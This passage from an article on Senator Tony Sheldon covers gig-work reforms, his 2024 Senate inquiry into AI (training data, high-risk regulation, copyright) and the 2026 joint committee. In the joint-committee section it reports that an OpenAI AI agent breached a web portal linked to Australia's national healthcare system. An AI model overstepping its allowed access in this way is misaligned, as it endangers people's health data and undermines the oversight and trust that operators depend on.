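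The dissenters also cited Geneva as a warning. Delivery companies there had to treat couriers as employees, and 1,000 of Uber Eats' roughly 1,300 couriers lost their work. The example, which came from Uber, is a serious objection to reclassifying everyone as an employee, but a much weaker one to the committee's final proposal, under which riders could remain contractors.

The dispute in 2022 was mainly about whether Australia had a crisis, as Sheldon claimed. The Coalition members of the committee cited an unemployment rate of 4.2 per cent. They also pointed out that labour hire made up about 1 per cent of the workforce and that the shares of contractors and fixed-term workers had barely changed in a decade. The unemployment rate is weak evidence against Sheldon's claim, because it doesn't measure the hours or leave of people who have work. The other figures are stronger evidence, and the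 majority's own evidence similarly put casual workers at about a quarter of employees from 1996 until the pandemic.

Sheldon relied instead on the share of workers in permanent full-time jobs with paid leave, which fell below half for the first time in 2018. But that decline partly reflected growth in part-time work, which the committee accepted could be secure. The majority made a good case that many insecure jobs were bad, but argued less convincingly that they were spreading quickly.

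Malcolm Roberts of One Nation, a right-wing populist party, took part without a vote and attached his own comments and recommendations. Like Labor, he was concerned about labour hire, and he had long campaigned for casual coal miners employed through labour hire firms. But he did not share Labor's trust in unions, and blamed the miners' union as well as the companies for their poor pay.

### From the inquiry to the Closing Loopholes laws

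Labor won government two months after the committee finished. It responded formally more than two years later, well past the Senate's three-month deadline. The government only noted every recommendation and said "a substantive government response is no longer appropriate", because so much time had passed and it had already changed the law. It said the committee's evidence had informed many of its reforms, which had put a substantial number of the recommendations into effect.

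The main reforms were two Acts known as Closing Loopholes. The 2023 Act allows the Fair Work Commission to order that labour hire workers receive at least what they would earn under the host company's own workplace agreement. The 2024 Act created the category of employee-like worker, for platform workers who are not employees but meet a further condition, such as having little bargaining power. It also gave the commission power to set standards for road transport.

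| What the inquiry proposed | What the laws did |
|---|---|
| A broader definition of employee | A new test based on how the working relationship operates in practice |
| Commission power to set pay for all forms of work | Power to set minimum standards for employee-like workers and in road transport |
| A low-cost national tribunal for contractors | No new tribunal, but the commission can hear disputes over unfair contract terms |
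| Workers' compensation premiums paid by platforms | No such duty; Safe Work Australia is helping to develop a national policy |
| Job security among the aims of the Fair Work Act | Added by a separate Act in 2022 |

The new employment test reduced the importance of the written contract, which had decided Franco's case. The 2024 Act also allowed people who had worked regularly through a platform for at least six months to challenge an unfair deactivation at the commission, which Manzoor could not do in 2021.

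Sheldon also chaired the Education and Employment Legislation Committee, which examined the original Closing Loopholes bill before parliament split it in two. Uber repeated its argument about waiting time, and The New Daily (2023) reported that Taylor wanted the law to exclude time online before a worker accepted a job. Tony Burke, the workplace relations minister, had by then offered the platforms some concessions, including requiring the commission to consult them before setting standards. According to The Canberra Times, DoorDash also wanted to stop the commission from setting penalty rates, the higher pay for times such as nights and weekends.

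Sheldon's committee supported the bill, but Burke was responsible for it and negotiated the changes. Sheldon's influence is easier to see in the earlier inquiry, which recommended minimum standards for contractors while Labor was still in opposition. The idea was not his alone, since the TWU and several academics had asked for something similar.

The laws gave the commission power to set standards but did not set a pay rate for gig work. In November 2025 the TWU, Uber Eats and DoorDash agreed on minimum pay for food delivery riders, to begin in July 2026 if the commission approved it. Four years earlier, at Sheldon's first hearing, Uber had refused to guarantee a minimum wage.

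## Chairing the 2024 inquiry into adopting artificial intelligence

The Senate set up its inquiry into AI on 26 March 2024, and Sheldon chaired it until it reported on 26 November. Eight days before creating the inquiry, the Senate had voted down a similar one that the opposition would have led.

### Rival motions in the Senate

James McGrath, a Coalition senator from Queensland, brought the first proposal to a vote on 18 March. His motion, printed in Senate Hansard (2024), called for a joint committee of senators and House members with an opposition chair. Its many subjects included jobs, skills, privacy and copyright. Carol Brown replied for the government that the proposed inquiry was broad and that there were "more targeted vehicles" for the subject. Labor and the Greens defeated the motion by 29 votes to 26. David Pocock, an independent senator, abstained, according to his *Voting Record*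 (2024). In a statement after the vote, McGrath said AI posed a severe threat to national security and job security.

On 26 March, Labor senator Anne Urquhart moved the second motion for its sponsors: Tim Ayres of Labor, David Shoebridge of the Greens, and Pocock. This time the chair would be a government senator and the deputy would come from the Greens, the minor parties or the independents, according to the Australian Senate's *Procedural Information Bulletin No. 380* (2024). McGrath tried to give the opposition the deputy's position and to add national security to the terms of reference, but lost by 28 votes to 31. The Senate then passed the motion by 33 to 26.

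McGrath complained that Labor had brought party politics back into AI after the Coalition had negotiated with it to keep them out. He had a point, because the new inquiry was hardly more targeted than the one Labor had rejected. It covered the benefits and risks of AI, the local industry, foreign regulation, democracy and the environment.

The resolution required the committee to elect as chair one of the government's two nominees, Sheldon or Fatima Payman, a first-term senator from Western Australia. Nobody in the debate recorded by Senate Hansard mentioned Sheldon as a candidate or explained why he should be chair. His experience can be inferred as a likely reason, because he had already run a long select committee inquiry in which senators questioned technology companies.

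The terms of reference did not mention work, although McGrath's rejected motion had. They covered the "opportunities and impacts" of AI in general, which left room for it. The longest chapter of the committee's full report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), is about industry, business and workers. About eight of its pages deal with jobs, workplaces, consultation and training, and about 14 with the creative industries. Unions for nurses, shop workers, finance staff and public servants are among the organisations cited, so the attention to work did not depend on the chair alone.

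### Questions about training data

The committee had six members. Besides Sheldon and Payman, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Members* lists Pocock, McGrath, the Liberal senator Linda Reynolds, and Shoebridge, who was deputy chair. Lisa Darmanin replaced Payman in July. The chair could break ties, so the two Labor senators could win a vote with the support of either Shoebridge or Pocock.

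The inquiry was much smaller than the job security inquiry, which had held 27 hearings. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Introduction and background* (2024) records 245 public submissions and six hearings between May and September, five in Canberra and one in Sydney. The committee also examined automated decision-making, whether or not the software used AI. Its definition of automated decision-making included systems that only recommend a decision to a person, and was broad enough to cover a delivery app that assigns jobs or flags a rider for removal.

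Much of the conflict at the hearings was about the text, images and other material used to train AI models. The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance, a union for journalists and performers, appeared in July. According to Global Voices' *Australian creatives push back against AI theft* (2026), it asked for a right to opt out of AI training, a law requiring companies to pay for the work they had used, and public disclosure of which work that was.

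On 16 August the committee asked Tulsee Doshi, who was in charge of responsible AI products at Google, why the company would not be open about its training data. Google also declined to say what user data had gone into its models. Amazon would not disclose how it had used data from its Alexa speakers, Kindle readers and Audible audiobooks.

Sheldon got clearer answers from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on 11 September. He asked Melinda Claybaugh, its global privacy director, whether the company had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to train AI. She denied it. Shoebridge then asked whether Meta had taken every photo and post since 2007 that users had not made private, and she agreed that it had. Claybaugh said Meta did not use the accounts of people under 18, but when Sheldon asked about photos of his children on his own public account, she agreed that Meta would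 collect them.

Google, Amazon and Meta also argued that training on Australian material helped AI systems represent Australian culture. The majority called this "farcical" in a passage reproduced by the Copyright Agency (2024), which collects licence fees for authors and publishers. The majority said the companies were investing for profit and should start by licensing the work. The profit motive does not disprove the companies' claim, since a model trained without Australian writing might well represent Australia less accurately, but that public benefit does not justify leaving the writers unpaid.

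When the final report came out, Sheldon accused the companies of evading questions about copyright material and personal information. "These tech giants aren't pioneers, they're pirates," he said, as quoted in AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’*. The accusation of evasion fits Google and Amazon better than Meta, which eventually gave a direct answer. "Pirates" implies that the companies broke the law, which was harder to establish because Australian copyright law applies to copying done in Australia, and the companies trained their largest models elsewhere.

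### What the committee recommended

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Final report* (2024) made 13 recommendations. The first was to pass a separate Act regulating high-risk AI across the whole economy, one of three options the government had published in September 2024. The other two were adapting existing rules one area at a time and passing a framework law that would amend other laws. Under the government's proposals, developers and users of high-risk AI would have duties such as testing their systems, keeping records and making sure a person could step in.

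The committee wanted high-risk AI to be defined in law by principles together with a list of particular uses that the government could add to. Principles, such as how serious a harm could be, are applied case by case. A list set in advance is clearer for businesses but soon goes out of date.

The committee also wanted the list of high-risk AI uses to include general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A model's developer would then have had the same obligations whether a customer used it to reject job applicants or to write recipes. This would have covered harmful uses that the developer did not foresee, but it would also have imposed the costs of high-risk regulation on a product that people mostly use for harmless tasks.

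Three recommendations dealt with work:

- The definition of high-risk AI should clearly include AI that affects people's rights at work, whichever method the government used to write it.
- The government should apply work health and safety law to the risks of AI in the workplace.
- The government should thoroughly consult workers, employers and their organisations on whether AI at work needed further regulation, and on what kind.

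The first of these could have covered software that assigns shifts or ranks staff, depending on how the law defined an effect on rights. The second relied on employers' existing legal duty to reduce risks to health and safety as far as is reasonably practicable. A dangerous pace of work is such a risk whether a manager or a program sets it. The third was about consultation on future rules and would not have required an employer to consult staff before installing an AI system.

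The committee proposed that developers disclose, license and pay for the copyright works in their training data. Licensing would go further than the opt-out the media union had requested, because companies would need permission before using a work. The committee also called for urgent consultation on paying creators when companies sell AI output based on their work. It proposed no method for doing this, which is difficult because a model's output rarely shows which of millions of works contributed to it.

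The remaining recommendations covered financial support for Australian AI, the growth of data centres, and automated decisions by companies and government. The committee recommended giving people a right to ask how a largely automated decision that seriously affected them was made. It also backed a legal framework for automated government decisions, which a royal commission had proposed after Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients.

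The committee's interim report, published on 10 October 2024, dealt with elections. Its proposals, some of which are reproduced in *Fakes* (barnoldlaw, 2024), included voluntary codes for labelling AI-generated content before the next federal election and a review of possible bans on political deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. In September, the Senate had extended the inquiry so that the committee could study the United States election in November. The committee concluded that AI appeared to have had no significant effect on the result, but it repeated its earlier recommendations.

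### Little room for catastrophic risk

The committee defined frontier AI models as general-purpose systems that could severely threaten public safety and global security, for example by helping people design chemical weapons or by evading human control. It treated artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like abilities across many tasks, more lightly. Its definition of that term refers to *The Terminator* and quotes Amazon's description of such a system as theoretical.

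The final report has no chapter on catastrophic risk, and its introduction to AI risks of every kind takes up only about nine pages. None of the 13 recommendations deals specifically with frontier models, though a law covering general-purpose models would have applied to them too.

Witnesses had asked for more than the committee recommended, including two measures supported by Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group. The group's *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI* describes its evidence in favour of an AI Safety Institute, which would evaluate advanced systems, support research on their safety and work with similar bodies abroad. Good Ancestors also proposed safety screening of synthetic DNA to help prevent someone from ordering the parts of a dangerous virus.

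In his comments on the final report, Sheldon talked about creative work, personal data and the need to "rein in big tech". He wanted strong protections for high-risk AI, but he described harms that companies were already causing. Catastrophic risk does not seem to have been a priority for him in 2024.

### Objections from both sides

The two Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, refused to support a dedicated law unless it was "absolutely necessary", AAP reported. They feared that extra rules would hold businesses back when "productivity growth is near-stagnant". But in their *Dissenting report* they called the governance of AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges and wanted any framework to protect intellectual property, cyber security and democratic institutions. They disagreed with the majority mainly over whether a new Act was needed.

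The productivity argument depends on regulation slowing the use of AI, but regulation could also increase it. A 2023 government discussion paper, cited in the final report, attributed Australia's relatively low use of AI partly to low public trust, which good rules might raise. The size of either effect in practice was a matter of judgment.

The Greens, whose senator was the deputy chair, thought the report fell short and called for a plan to deal with AI's environmental impact. The final report had a chapter on energy, water and land use, but it led to only one recommendation, a general request to manage the growth of AI infrastructure. Pocock supported all the recommendations and said some needed to go "further, faster". He wanted the government to restrict AI at the next opportunity in parliament and to ban AI-generated election material before the next election, so the interim report's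 voluntary codes were weaker than he wanted.

### The government keeps to existing laws

The Australian Government (2026) responded to the interim and final reports in March 2026, more than a year after the Senate's deadline. It chose to rely on existing laws and an AI Safety Institute, which is not a regulator. It therefore did not adopt the committee's main recommendation, even though Sheldon, the committee's chair, belonged to the governing party. Good Ancestors had more success with its proposal for an institute, although the committee had not adopted that proposal.

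Existing laws still give workers some protection. Safety law applies to a workplace that uses AI, and the Closing Loopholes laws allow some app workers to challenge an unfair deactivation. But these laws mostly bind the business that uses the software, while the committee had wanted to regulate the developer as well.

In October 2025, before the response came out, the government ruled out a copyright exception that would have let companies train AI on protected works without permission. This partial victory for creators kept the existing law in place but did not create the disclosure rules or payment system the committee had proposed.

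### The joint committee of 2026

Parliament returned to the subject in August 2026 with a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, described it as an opposition initiative that the government had backed. The Liberal Party wanted it to examine national security, productivity, living standards and whether existing laws were adequate. The committee was close to what McGrath had proposed in 2024. Jonno Duniam, an opposition senator, became co-chair. It is unclear whether Sheldon was a member.

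The new inquiry was urgent because an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had breached a web portal linked to the national healthcare system in June 2026. The breach did not become public until September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee in October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes the early advice that the committee then sent to the prime minister in a letter. The committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The letter caused a dispute, and The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports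 an accusation that the government had vetted it.

On 10 November, Albanese announced mandatory AI safety and security protections. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* linked the proposal to the incident at the health portal. Eight months earlier, the government had considered an institute without regulatory powers sufficient. The joint committee released its final report later that month, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* summarises the report's advice on regulation, work and copyright.

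| Subject | Sheldon's committee, 2024 | Joint committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A dedicated law for high-risk AI, covering general-purpose models | An AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI |
| Work | AI affecting rights at work treated as high-risk; safety law applied to AI | Government to encourage employers to consult workers before they introduce AI |
| Copyright | Disclosure, licences and payment for works used in training | Payment for works used in training, with penalties for companies that do not comply |
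| Advanced models | No separate recommendation | Early access for security agencies and other conditions on training in Australia |

The two committees largely agreed on copyright, though the second added penalties. The second also did more about advanced models. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported training them in Australia, with conditions on the companies and national standards for data centres' energy and water use.

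The advice on work changed the most. The joint committee heard that employees often felt management had imposed AI on them, and it wanted employers to be encouraged to consult staff before a system went into use. Sheldon's committee had not asked for that, but it had wanted binding rules for AI that affected workers' rights, while the joint committee's proposal was voluntary.

Sheldon's view of the 2026 proposals is unknown, as no public statement by him on AI from 2025 or 2026 has been found. The positions he took in 2024 are the latest clear evidence of his views on AI.
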